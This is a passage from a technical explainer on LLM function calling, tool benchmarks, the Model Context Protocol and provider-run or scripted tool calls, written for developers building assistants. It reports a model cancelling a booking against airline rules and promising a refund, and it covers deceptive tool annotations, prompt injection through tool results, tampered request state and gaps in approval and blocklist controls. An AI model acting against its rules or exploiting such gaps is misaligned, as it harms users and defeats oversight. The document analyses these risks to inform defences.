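| Required | At least one call | Which tools, the arguments |
| Forced function | Exactly one call to a named tool | The arguments |
| None | Text only | The words of its answer |
| Allowed subset | Calls to listed tools only | Whether to call, which listed tools, the arguments |
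| Parallel calls off | At most one call at a time | Everything else, one step at a time |

Forcing a call is useful when the developer knows an operation has to happen, such as looking up an order before discussing it. But it also prevents the model from asking a question first. If a developer forces get_weather in strict mode and the user hasn't named a city, the model has to guess, unless the schema accepts "null". If the application leaves the setting on "required" for every pass through the loop, the model can never give a final answer, because every output has to contain another call.

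The allowed subset can change during a conversation. A bank's assistant might be allowed to use only search tools until the customer proves her identity, and then also the tool for blocking a card. The developer could instead remove the other definitions from the request, but OpenAI recommends keeping the full list and restricting the subset, because an unchanged list lets the provider reuse earlier processing at a lower price.

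With parallel calls, a model can request the weather in five cities at once and save four round trips. This is riskier when operations depend on each other. For example, a model might request a flight cancellation and a replacement booking in the same output, before seeing whether either worked. The example code in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* switches parallel calls off, so the model reads the result of each call before it writes the next.

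### Leaving known arguments out

When the application fills in arguments it already knows, such as the identifier of Maya's open meeting, it also limits what the model can choose. If Maya has set her assistant to Celsius, the developer can remove "unit" from the schema and have the application add it after the model writes the call. The model then has no field for choosing a different unit, whatever the conversation contains.

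This hardly matters for a temperature, but it does for a refund, which is OpenAI's example. If the customer has already picked an order from a menu, the refund function should have no field for the order number, and the code should supply the number instead. A customer who types somebody else's order number may still get the model to call the function at the wrong moment, but the refund can only apply to the order she selected. As long as the application has the right order, removing the field makes it impossible to refund a different one, whereas instructing the model not to do so would only make the mistake unlikely.

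This doesn't work when the application doesn't know the value. If the customer writes "the blue jacket I bought in March", a model is good at matching her words to an order. The developer can still limit the damage from a wrong value by listing only her own orders as allowed values in the schema for that conversation.

OpenAI similarly advises developers to combine two functions if one always has to follow the other, so that the model can't omit the second.

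### How well models choose a tool and fill it in

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the most widely used test of function calling. For many questions, software splits the model's call into a function name and arguments and compares them with accepted answers, without running the function. The leading models did very well on single calls, but memory, long tasks and decisions that depend on earlier results remained difficult.

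Recent results on version 4 of the benchmark show the same pattern in smaller models. The base model in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) got 95.5% of simple Python calls right but only 21.9% of multi-turn tasks, which need several calls over a conversation. In *TOUMAII* (2026), IBM's Granite 4.1 3B scored 23.0% on multi-turn tasks. Memory tasks, in which the model has to use tools to store and look up facts because it can't see the earlier chat, are hard for larger models too. In *AgenticQwen* (2026), the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 25.6% on them and 46.5% on web search. These open models are well behind the best ones, so their scores are better evidence of which tasks are hard than of what current systems can do.

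BFCL also tests whether a model holds back when none of the tools fits the question. Granite did so 76.0% of the time and called an unsuitable tool for about a quarter of these questions. Training on more examples of tool use lowered this score. After *TOUMAII*'s training, it was between 65.8% and 69.2%, depending on which part of the data the researchers used. The score for calling a tool when one did fit rose from 81.25% to 87.5%, but that is a rise from 13 to 14 right answers out of 16, so the improvement may come from a single question. The model in *Small agents should know what their tools do* also got worse at holding back after training, from 88.8% to 75.0% on one set of questions and from 81.1% to 74.4% on another, while its multi-turn score rose to 26.6%.

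A high score for not calling a tool when none is needed can also be misleading. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) found that models which could barely call tools had almost perfect scores, because they never called the wrong one. This score is informative only alongside the model's score on questions that do need a tool.

Stronger models also have trouble with requests they can't or shouldn't fulfil straight away. CAR-bench, a test for in-car assistants, includes ordinary tasks, tasks where a necessary tool or piece of information is missing, and ambiguous requests. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three attempts on 80% of the ordinary tasks, 48% of the tasks with something missing, and 46% of the ambiguous requests. An assistant that handles ordinary tasks well may therefore still make something up when it should say that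 it can't help.

### The same request several times

τ-bench, which the customer-service company Sierra launched in June 2024, tests whole conversations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes how its tasks work. A second model plays a customer with a history, preferences and a goal, such as an earlier flight, and the assistant has tools for looking up and changing bookings and a set of rules to follow. Software then compares the final database with the correct one.

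Because models produce varying outputs, the benchmark also repeats each task. *WRIT* (2026) gives the formula for the resulting score, pass^k, which estimates the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts, c is the number that succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. If an assistant completes a task in three of four attempts, pass^1 is 3/4. Of the six possible pairs of attempts, three contain only successes, so pass^2 is 3/6. Pass^4 is 0, because one attempt failed.

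According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o originally completed 61% of τ-bench's shopping tasks in one attempt, but only 25% eight times in a row. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. So GPT-4o nearly always got some tasks right and nearly always got others wrong.

Models have since become much better at these tasks. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that leading models routinely score above 80% on the older airline, retail and telecom tasks. Sierra has therefore added banking tasks, in which the assistant must search 698 documents for the rules and some of the tools. These tasks take 9.5 tool calls on average. In March 2026, the best model completed 25.5% of them. When Sierra gave it the right documents, it still completed only about 40%, so most of the failures came from deciding what to do or carrying it out, rather than from finding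 the documents.

Newer benchmarks repeat their tasks too. *E-Bench* (2026) has assistants change data in realistic software products and gives no credit for partly correct changes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times.

| Test | Model | One attempt | Several in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | GPT-4o | 61% | 25% (8 attempts) |
| τ-bench banking | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (4 attempts) |
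| τ-bench banking | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 attempts) |
| *E-Bench* | Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 58.8% (3 attempts) |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% (20 attempts) |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% (20 attempts) |

Scores from different tests aren't comparable because the tasks and numbers of attempts differ, but the last two rows can be compared. GPT-6 Astra completed only about a quarter more tasks than GPT-5.2 in a single attempt, but its chance of 20 successes in a row was four times as high. By contrast, Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of the same 507 tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but its chance of 20 successes in a row was 17.6%. One success in several attempts is enough for a programmer who can try again until the code works, but consistency probably matters more to a customer whose refund could go to the wrong account.

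### What the tests leave out

A good assistant should ask when it is missing information, but BFCL's multi-turn tasks don't reward it for doing so. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) examined the tasks in which the user leaves out a necessary value or the benchmark removes a necessary tool. The script supplies the missing value or tool in the next turn, whatever the model has done, and the benchmark doesn't score whether the model asked or guessed. BFCL's maintainers once added a check for this but removed it eight days later.

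τ-bench has a related weakness. In some tasks the correct response is to refuse, for example when a customer wants to cancel a ticket that the rules don't allow her to cancel. The software checks that the database hasn't changed, so an assistant that refuses every request passes. It also can't detect unnecessary reading. An assistant that opens ten other customers' bookings before finding the right one leaves the database as it was and gets full marks. Neither τ-bench nor BFCL puts hostile instructions into tool results, which is one of the main dangers in real use.

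Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys and contradictory rules. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* release corrected many such errors in 2026. The simulated customers can also end the conversation too early or reveal their hidden instructions. Small differences between models' scores therefore mean little. On OpenRouter's airline leaderboard in November 2026, only 3.3 points separated first place from twentieth, and many of the models' scores varied by 2 or 3 points from run to run.

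These benchmarks also measure models in applications that run nearly every valid call. In one of OpenRouter's runs, a customer asked to cancel a basic economy ticket. She had booked it more than 24 hours earlier and had no insurance, so the rules didn't allow the cancellation. GPT-4o mini looked up the booking, cancelled it anyway and promised her a refund of $208. In another run of the same task, it refused. The fare type, booking time and insurance were in the database, so a few lines of code in the cancellation tool could have blocked the cancellation in both runs.

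## The Model Context Protocol: tools supplied by independent servers

Function calling lets a model request an operation, but someone still has to write the tool. The developer of Maya's assistant wrote the weather tool's definition and the code behind it. The developer of a rival assistant has to write both again, possibly in another model provider's format. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* (2026) explains that MCP was a response to this repetition.

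If M applications each need to reach N services and there is no standard, developers may have to write M × N integrations, one for every pair. A standard reduces this to M + N pieces of software, because each application adds support for it once and each service gets one server. For 10 applications and 50 services, that is 60 instead of 500. The actual reduction is smaller, because few applications need all 50 services and products support different parts of the standard.

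The standard also changes who writes the tools. With plain function calling, the application's developer usually writes both the description that the model reads and the code that runs. The company behind the service, or a volunteer, often writes both under MCP. Maya's assistant can therefore give its model tools that the assistant's developer has never seen.

### Applications, clients and servers

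The application creates a *client* for each server it uses, a component that exchanges messages with only that server. The server may be a small program on Maya's laptop or a web service with thousands of customers. It receives only what its client sends, so an issue tracker's server receives no part of Maya's conversation unless the application or the model includes it in a call.

The model normally sends and receives no MCP messages, because it only exchanges text with the application. (A model provider can also connect to the server itself, which leaves the application with less to check.)

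### Reporting a broken projector

Maya types, "The boardroom projector is broken again. Can you report it?" Her employer records such problems in an issue tracker, a shared list of faults and tasks. The company that makes the tracker runs an MCP server for it, and Maya has linked her account.

The application has already requested the server's list of tools. The messages below follow the format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) but omit the `_meta` field that every real request includes.

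```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list"}
```

The server replies under the same id:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [{
      "name": "create_issue",
      "description": "Report a new problem in one project.",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "project": {"type": "string"},
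          "title": {"type": "string"}
        },
        "required": ["project", "title"]
      }
    }],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "private"
  }
}
```

The application translates this into a function definition for its model provider. It can copy the description and put the schema under "parameters". Names need more care, because two servers may both offer a tool called "search". The application can add a prefix of its own, which gives the following:

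```json
{
  "name": "tracker_create_issue",
  "description": "Report a new problem in one project.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "project": {"type": "string"},
      "title": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["project", "title"]
  }
}
```

The next steps are ordinary function calling. The application sends the definition along with Maya's message, and the model writes a call to tracker_create_issue. The application parses the call, makes whatever checks its developer has built in, removes the prefix and sends the server a request:

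```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_issue",
    "arguments": {
      "project": "facilities",
      "title": "Boardroom projector not working"
    }
  }
}
```

The server checks Maya's credentials, creates the issue and returns the result:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Created issue FAC-212."}],
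    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The application adds the text to the context, and the model tells Maya that it has reported the fault as FAC-212.

MCP connects the application to the server, so it normally relies on function calling to connect the application to the model. The standard doesn't require function calling, since it "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs". A developer could instead list the tools in an ordinary prompt and search the model's answer for a tool request, as ReAct did, or let Maya pick a tool from a menu without using a model.

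As with function calling, the application can also hide tools, rewrite their descriptions or refuse calls. But it is harder for the application to fill in arguments itself, as a shop's application can fill in the order number for a refund. A general-purpose assistant connected to an unfamiliar tracker has no built-in rule for what "project" should contain, so it usually leaves that argument to the model.

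When a call fails, the type of failure affects what information the model receives. A request for a tool that doesn't exist produces a protocol error, which the application may keep from the model. If the tracker rejects the project name, the server returns a normal result with "isError" set to true and an explanation. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends passing such explanations to the model so that it can correct the call. The tool's author can therefore influence the model's next call as well as its first.

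### Prompts, resources and tools in practice

MCP divides control of prompt templates, data (which it calls *resources*) and tools among the user, the application and the model. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* illustrates the division with slash commands, file contents and requests that write data. A tracker's server might offer all three:

| What the server offers | Who is meant to control it | Example |
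|---|---|---|
| Prompt | User | Maya picks "Summarise this week's faults" from a menu |
| Resource | Application | The assistant attaches the issue that Maya has open |
| Tool | Model | The model calls create_issue |

Many applications support only part of the protocol. According to the Model Context Protocol's undated list *Example Clients*, 5ire and AgentAI support tools but neither prompts nor resources, Amazon Q CLI supports tools and prompts, and AgenticFlow supports all three. In a table from a small software project, discord-mcp's *Client capability matrix* (2026), tools work in every client listed, and Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Cursor can also read resources.

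An issue tracker's author who wants to reach every application therefore has a good reason to offer a get_issue tool instead of a resource, or at least alongside one. In a product that supports only tools, the model then decides when an issue's text enters the context, although the standard assigns that decision to the application. This shift can happen simply because product makers built support for tools first, even if no one judged that models are better at choosing what to read.

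The categories also overlap within the standard. A tool result can contain a resource or a link to one, so a model's call can bring in data that the application did not attach. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", but an application may require a click before each call. The three labels are best read as a guide to intended use, because nothing in the messages enforces them.

### Requirements and recommendations

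For tools, the Model Context Protocol specification divides its requirements ("MUST") and recommendations ("SHOULD") as follows:

| Measure | Who carries it out | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Validate all tool inputs | Server | MUST |
| Apply access controls and limit the rate of calls | Server | MUST |
| Sanitise tool outputs | Server | MUST |
| Distrust a tool's annotations unless the server is trusted | Client | MUST |
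| Give a person the ability to deny calls | Application | SHOULD |
| Ask for confirmation of sensitive operations | Client | SHOULD |
| Show the arguments to the user before sending them | Client | SHOULD |
| Check results before the model reads them | Client | SHOULD |
| Keep a log of tool use | Client | SHOULD |

Most of the standard's requirements apply to the server, which is the part Maya is least able to inspect. The standard recommends, but does not require, the measures that would let her step in. An application can therefore comply even if it runs every call without showing it to anyone, or puts its confirmation button in an obscure menu.

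Stricter wording might change less than it appears to, because the server couldn't check whether an application had followed the rule. The tools/call request above would look the same whether Maya had approved it or nobody had seen it. A firm requirement would still give customers and auditors a standard to hold a product to.

The requirement about *annotations* does limit what a server's author can decide. Annotations are optional labels for a tool's behaviour, such as whether it is read-only or destructive. If an assistant skipped the confirmation box for read-only tools, an author could avoid the box by labelling a tool that deletes issues as read-only. The assistant therefore has to ignore annotations unless it has a reason to trust the server. The specification doesn't settle how to establish that trust, and tool descriptions can be deceptive too.

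### The July 2026 version

*MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes MCP's early design as suited to an application connecting to a server program on the same computer. The two programs opened a connection, identified themselves to each other and kept the connection open. This worked less well when companies began to run servers for many users over the internet. A busy service runs many copies of its server, and the copy that received a user's second request might have no record of the first. Operators had to send all of a user's requests to the same copy or give the copies a shared store of session data.

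The version dated 2026-07-28 removes the initial handshake between client and server, along with sessions. Every request now carries its protocol version and a list of what the client can do, so any copy of the server can handle it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the revisions in full.

A server may still need to connect one call with the next. For a shopping basket, it can return an identifier such as "bsk_a1b2c3", which the model includes in later calls. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that this works better than hidden session data, because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another. However, the model can also pass the wrong identifier, and knowing an identifier doesn't prove permission, so the server should check on every call that the user may access that basket.

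Sessions also no longer affect which tools a server lists. The list may depend on the user's credentials, so the server can omit a tool for deleting projects if Maya's account can't delete them. But the list must not change as a side effect of earlier calls. For example, a bank's server can't start listing its card-blocking tool because a previous call confirmed the customer's identity. Instead, the application has to withhold the tool until the customer's identity is confirmed, or the customer has to obtain new credentials.

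Another change helps companies enforce rules between the application and the server. Requests sent over the web must now include the method and the tool's name in their headers, which are labels attached to a web message. A company can route all its MCP traffic through a gateway that checks these headers and blocks, for example, every call to delete_issue, whatever the assistant's developer intended. A server's author can also mark certain arguments, such as a database's region, to be copied into headers. Passwords and personal data shouldn't be included, because the machines that relay the message can read the headers.

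Tool lists now come with caching instructions. In the projector example, "ttlMs" is a hint that the application can reuse the list for five minutes (300,000 milliseconds), and "private" means that shared intermediaries may not store it. Servers should also return tools in a fixed order so that model providers can reuse earlier processing when the definitions enter the context.

Caching the tool list saves work, but the list can go out of date because authors can revise their tools at any time. The application can ask the server to notify it of changes. Willison, in *39 posts tagged “model-context-protocol”*, quotes the software developer Steve Krouse, who sees this freedom to revise as an advantage. Krouse argues that changing an ordinary programming interface breaks other developers' code, whereas a model reads an MCP server's definitions afresh each time. But if Maya's employer reviewed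 create_issue in June, the review may not cover the version her assistant calls in October.

### When the server has a question

Suppose the company has two boardrooms, and Maya's request doesn't specify which one has the broken projector. Before July 2026, the server could send a question to the client while her original request stayed open. But people may take minutes or hours to answer, and network equipment often closes a connection that has been idle for too long.

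*Multi Round-Trip Requests* avoid the wait. The server ends the first exchange by returning its question:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "room": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Which floor is the boardroom on?",
          "requestedSchema": {
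            "type": "object",
            "properties": {"floor": {"type": "integer"}},
            "required": ["floor"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "eyJwcm9qZWN0Ijo..."
  }
}
```

The application shows Maya a form with one field. When she enters 4, the client repeats the original call under a new id and attaches her answer:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
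  "params": {
    "name": "create_issue",
    "arguments": {
      "project": "facilities",
      "title": "Boardroom projector not working"
    },
    "inputResponses": {
      "room": {"action": "accept", "content": {"floor": 4}}
    },
    "requestState": "eyJwcm9qZWN0Ijo..."
  }
}
```

The server now has all the required information and creates the issue. The model doesn't have to write a second call, so it can't change the title or fill in a guessed floor.

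The "requestState" string lets a server that kept no record of the first request continue it. The client has to return the string unchanged, but Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires the server to treat it as though an attacker had written it. If the string records that Maya may edit the facilities project, for instance, a tampered client could replace "facilities" with "payroll". The server must therefore protect any string that affects permissions, for example with a code computed from the text and a secret key. The code no longer matches if the text is changed.

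Reusing an unaltered string can also cause trouble. The server should include the user's identity, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request in the string, so that it can't accompany a different request. Someone could still repeat the same request before the string expires, so the server has to keep its own record of operations that must happen only once, such as redeeming a voucher.

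This mechanism lets a tool's author request confirmation even if the application doesn't. A tracker could display "Delete this project and its 340 issues?" before deleting anything. But the author also writes the question, and the application supplies the answer, so the server can't verify that Maya typed it. For sensitive input such as a password, the server can instead send the address of a web page where Maya enters her data without it passing through the client.

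The server can't rely on getting an answer. It is allowed to ask only for kinds of input the client supports, and the application may abandon the call.

### Why the maintainers deprecated sampling

Besides asking the user questions, a server may need text from a language model during a call. For instance, if Maya's projector has failed before, the tracker might use a model to compare her report with forty older ones. *Sampling* let the server send a prompt to the application, which ran it through its own model and returned the output. The server's author needed no account with a model provider, and the application controlled which model ran.

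This made the application responsible for a request that an outsider had written. Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended that users be able to see and edit the prompt before the model received it, and review the output before the server received it. A tool that needed five outputs could therefore show Maya ten screens before she got one result. Developers also had to choose a model for each request and, in later versions, let the server's prompts use tools of their own.

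Few applications supported sampling, although it had been available since November 2024. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers proposed deprecating it, citing its complexity, its low adoption, the ease of calling a model provider directly, and the risk of prompt injection and data theft. They wrote that a correct implementation "requires" human approval, among other things, although the specification had only recommended it. Product makers who took the recommendation seriously seem to have had about as much work as if it had been mandatory.

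Sampling still works and will remain in the specification for at least twelve months after July 2026. The suggested replacement is for the server to call a model provider with its own API key. The maintainers expect this to improve security. That is plausible for the application, because outsiders can no longer send prompts to its model. But when the tracker sends Maya's report to a language model, she can no longer see the prompt, choose the provider or refuse. She can only protect herself by limiting what reaches the tracker.

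The maintainers deprecated *roots* at the same time. Applications used roots to specify which folders a server should work in. The server could ignore them, even though they looked like a permission setting.

### Calls with nobody present

Much of MCP's design assumes that a person is nearby to answer questions and approve calls. Soria Parra and Delimarsky write in *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026) that authorisation is also designed around someone approving access in a browser, while more and more calls come from agents whose user is absent. One of their priorities is a standard way to identify such agents.

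Another priority is to let servers report events, so that applications don't have to keep checking for them. An extension for this is now final. With it, a new fault in the tracker could start Maya's assistant at three in the morning. Whoever reported the fault would determine when the assistant acts, and Maya would have decided only to switch the feature on.

The project's blog, Model Context Protocol's *Posts*, describes a draft extension in which the application asks the user before sending a file. If no user is present, the agent's policy determines whether the file is sent. That is probably unavoidable for work done overnight, but it means a rule written earlier replaces the user's decision about that particular file.

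### Who runs the standard, and who uses it

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. On 9 December 2025 it donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation. Its top-tier members, which pay $350,000 each, are these three companies and others including Amazon's cloud division, Google and Microsoft. MCP therefore no longer belongs to a single AI company, though the largest ones help fund the foundation that holds it.

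The Core Maintainers help decide which proposals enter the specification, and working groups review proposals in their own areas. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) commits the lead maintainers to two versions a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027. A recommendation such as the one on human approval could become a requirement through the maintainers' process.

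Use of MCP has grown quickly by the available measures. At the time of the transfer, the MCP Protocol Blog reported over 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building clients and servers, and 10,000 active servers. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads above 400 million, and Soria Parra and Delimarsky put them close to half a billion. These figures come from people who promote MCP. They don't count users or tool calls, and automated tests can download the same kit many times a day.

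Anthropic's directory for Claude lists over 950 servers, less than a tenth of the number active in late 2025. Connecting an unlisted server takes more effort, so a provider's choice of what to list affects which servers most of its users can reach.

### The cost of many tools

The model receives an MCP tool as a function definition, so function-calling tests such as BFCL and τ-bench are a reasonable guide to how well models will use it. These tests may overestimate performance, however, because one team wrote each benchmark's tools to work together, while an MCP application may combine tools from several authors who never saw one another's descriptions.

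Those descriptions also take up space in the model's context. Willison cites an estimate from August 2025 that GitHub's MCP server added 93 tools and 55,000 tokens, nearly a third of the 176,000 tokens then usable in some programming assistants. GitHub's server later became smaller, and many models now accept much longer contexts, but 93 tools is still far more than the 20 that OpenAI suggests as a limit. An application can save space by loading only the tools likely to be needed, but then a person or a search program has to select those tools before the model can choose among them.

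Programming assistants that can run commands on a computer can often use an existing command-line program, such as GitHub's, instead of MCP. Models already know GitHub's program from training. Willison says he stopped using MCP for such work in 2025, but he still defends it where people want tighter control. An MCP application can limit which services the model reaches, keep passwords and access keys out of the model's context, and record what the model did. An assistant with free use of a command line and the internet is much harder to control in those ways.

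### Neighbouring standards

Other open standards serve different purposes. OpenAPI describes web services for programmers, and an application can turn these descriptions into function definitions. AGENTS.md, which OpenAI donated to the Agentic AI Foundation, is a file of instructions for programming assistants. Agent Skills, which Anthropic donated in October 2026, packages instructions and scripts that an assistant can load when a task needs them. Both formats mainly provide instructions for how a model should work, while other software connects it to outside services.

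The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to one another. An agent publishes a card describing what it can do, and another agent can then send it a task and follow the task's progress. Google gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and AI Central reports that more than 150 organisations support it.

An application has less control when it delegates a task to another agent than when it calls a tool. If Maya's assistant calls create_issue through MCP, the application can inspect the operation and its arguments before it runs. If the assistant instead asks the building company's agent to "get the projector fixed", the application can approve that request but can't see the agent's tools or intermediate steps. The agent might order a part, book an engineer or cancel Friday's meeting in the boardroom, none of which Maya's application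 would have approved.

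## Calls run by the model provider or by generated code

In ordinary function calling, and in MCP when the application has its own client, every call stops at the application. Each stop adds a round trip to the model provider, and each result takes up space in the context. Providers have therefore started running some calls on their own servers and letting models write short programs that make many calls in one go. Both approaches are faster, but they can give the application fewer chances to step in.

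### Several searches inside one request

Maya asks, "Are trains to Brussels running on Friday?" Her assistant uses Claude with web search turned on. Web search is a *provider-run tool*, which means that Anthropic's servers run it. The application sends a single request, and a loop much like the one in function calling then runs at Anthropic. In simplified form:

```
repeat at most 10 times:
    output = model(context, tools)
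    add output to context and response
    if output contains no tool call:
        return response, "end_turn"
    if output calls a tool that the application runs:
        return response, "tool_use"
    for each call in output:
        result = run the call on Anthropic's servers
        add result to context and response
return response, "pause_turn"
```

Claude might search for strikes, find that the unions have called one, fetch the railway's notice and then answer. The application receives the queries, the results and the answer together. Anthropic's *Server tools* explains that a block of type "server_tool_use" records each call, so the developer can log what ran. An application that receives the response piece by piece can show Maya each query as the model writes it, but the loop continues without her approval.

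The loop pauses when it reaches its iteration limit, which Anthropic sets at 10 per request by default. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* tells developers to send the paused response back if they want Claude to continue. The new request has its own limit, so an application that allows five continuations allows up to 60 iterations. An application that always continues has no overall limit, and Anthropic advises developers to cap the number of continuations. The pause depends only on the iteration count, so a single search that reveals private information does not trigger it.

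If Claude requests a web page and one of the application's own tools in the same output, Anthropic holds back the web request until the application returns its tool's result. In the meantime, the application can read the page's address and can abandon the turn. Developers can't rely on this as a safeguard, because it only happens when the model writes both calls in the same output.

The controls a developer sets beforehand are more dependable. For Maya's question, the developer could use a list of allowed domains to restrict web search to the railway's own site. A request can include a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked ones, but not both. In web search, an entry can include a path, such as "example.com/blog". Web fetch, the tool that loads a page from a given address, matches only whole domains. An entry with a path never matches anything there, so blocking "example.com/private"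 does not stop Claude from fetching those pages.

### When the provider connects to MCP servers

When Maya reported the broken projector, her application sent the call through its own MCP client. OpenAI and Anthropic can also act as the client. The application supplies the server's address and, if necessary, an access token for Maya's account. The provider then fetches the tool list, gives the definitions to the model and sends the model's calls to the server.

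By default, OpenAI asks for approval before each of these calls in its Responses API, the interface through which developers send requests to its models. The model's call to create_issue produces an item like this in the response:

```json
{
  "type": "mcp_approval_request",
  "id": "mcpr_1",
  "server_label": "tracker",
  "name": "create_issue",
  "arguments": "{\"project\":\"facilities\",\"title\":\"Boardroom projector not working\"}"
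}
```

Nothing has reached the tracker's create_issue tool yet. The application allows the call by sending a new request that contains:

```json
{
  "type": "mcp_approval_response",
  "approval_request_id": "mcpr_1",
  "approve": true
}
```

OpenAI then calls the server, and an "mcp_call" item records the arguments and the output. Each approval covers one call. The approval request goes to the application, whose code could return "true" every time without showing Maya anything. The developer can also set "require_approval" to "never" for the whole server or only for particular tools. OpenAI's introductory example uses "never" because it only reads public documentation.

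By contrast, Anthropic enables all of a server's tools by default, according to its *MCP connector*. The developer can switch each tool on or off and choose whether its definition loads at the start, but neither setting makes a call wait for approval.

| | OpenAI, Responses API | Anthropic, MCP connector |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available if the developer sets nothing | All | All |
| Approval if the developer sets nothing | Before each call | None |
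| How to limit the tools | List the allowed ones | Enable or disable each one |
| What the application normally sees before a call | Tool and arguments | Nothing |
| What it sees afterwards | Arguments and output | Arguments and output |

The connector doesn't include a step for a person to confirm each change, so Anthropic recommends that developers who want one disable the tools that write or delete. The assistant then can't report the projector unless the application offers create_issue in another way. The application can do this by connecting to the server itself, and Anthropic provides code that converts MCP tools into ordinary tools for this purpose.

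It also matters whether the developer lists the tools to enable or the tools to disable. Suppose the developer disables only delete_project, and the tracker's author later renames that tool remove_project. Anthropic's API returns no error for a tool name that the server no longer has, and the new name is enabled by default, so the model can now delete projects. If the developer had instead enabled only create_issue, the renamed tool would have stayed off.

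A new beta feature helps with such changes by letting the developer copy the server's current tool list into the request. The API then uses exactly those names, descriptions and schemas without fetching them from the server again. Maya's employer could review create_issue in June and be sure the model still has the same definition in October. The code behind the tool can still change, since it runs on the tracker's computers.

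OpenAI's other products have different defaults. OpenAI's *MCP connections* says that with the Agents API, which runs the agent's loop for the developer, the application doesn't need to handle each call. In ChatGPT, the user has to confirm a write action manually, according to OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations*. Because defaults vary even between products from the same company, the developer has to look up the default for each product.

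### One script, fifty calls

Maya then asks, "How much did we claim for taxis in September?" There are 50 expense claims for the month, and the application has a get_expense tool that returns one claim at a time. Suppose each claim takes 200 tokens.

If the model requests the 50 claims one by one, it has to run 51 times, once for each call and once for the answer. Each run includes all the earlier results, so at 200 tokens per claim the model processes 200 × (0 + 1 + … + 50) = 255,000 tokens of claims. Requesting all 50 in parallel reduces this to two runs and 10,000 tokens, but the model still has to pick out the taxi claims and add up their amounts, which ordinary code does more reliably.

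With *programmatic tool calling*, the model writes that code:

```python
total = 0
for n in range(1, 51):
    claim = json.loads(await get_expense({"id": f"EXP-{n}"}))
    if claim["category"] == "taxi":
        total += claim["amount"]
print(f"Taxi claims: {total}")
```

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* explains that Anthropic runs the script in an isolated container on its servers. When the script calls get_expense, it pauses, and the application receives an ordinary tool call for EXP-1 with a label showing that code made it. The application looks up the claim and returns it, but the result goes to the script and not into the model's context. After 50 of these exchanges, the script prints "Taxi claims: 1284". Only this line enters the context, and the model uses it to answer Maya.

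The application still runs every lookup, but the model no longer reads the claims. If a taxi fare from London is in pounds, the script adds pounds to euros and prints a total that looks normal. The model might have noticed the currency if the claims had been in its context.

Anthropic reports savings from its own tests and traffic:

| Work | Effect of programmatic calling |
|---|---|
| Project management with 75 tools | About 38% fewer billed input tokens, same accuracy |
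| Customer service (τ²-bench) | About 8% higher cost, same scores |
| Web research (BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA) | 24% fewer input tokens, 11% better performance on average |
| Ordinary requests with 10 to 49 tools | Typically 20% to 40% fewer tokens |

Putting the calls in a script doesn't help in customer service, because the assistant makes only one or two calls per turn and usually needs to read one result before choosing the next. The script saves no model runs, but the developer still pays for writing and starting it.

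The time saved also depends on whether the calls would otherwise run one at a time or in parallel. Anthropic points out that a direct call needs a full run of the model, and Navid (2025), in *Programmatic tool calling (PTC)*, claims a substantial reduction in waiting time for tasks with several calls. If each run takes two seconds, Maya waits 102 seconds for the 51 runs needed to make the calls one at a time, or four seconds for the two runs needed with a script, plus the time for the lookups. Making the 50 calls in parallel also takes just two runs, so the script then saves tokens but little or no time.

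### What a reviewer can see and stop

Whether a script can hide 50 operations behind one depends on who runs the tools. If the application runs them, both providers return the script with its first calls. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a "program" item containing the generated JavaScript, followed by a separate item for each call. The application can read the script before returning the first result, and it can refuse any call.

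Reading the script is useful but not sufficient. Anyone who understands Python can see that Maya's script only reads claims. Suppose, however, that another script contains this line:

```python
await pay_claim({"account": claim["account"], "amount": claim["amount"]})
```

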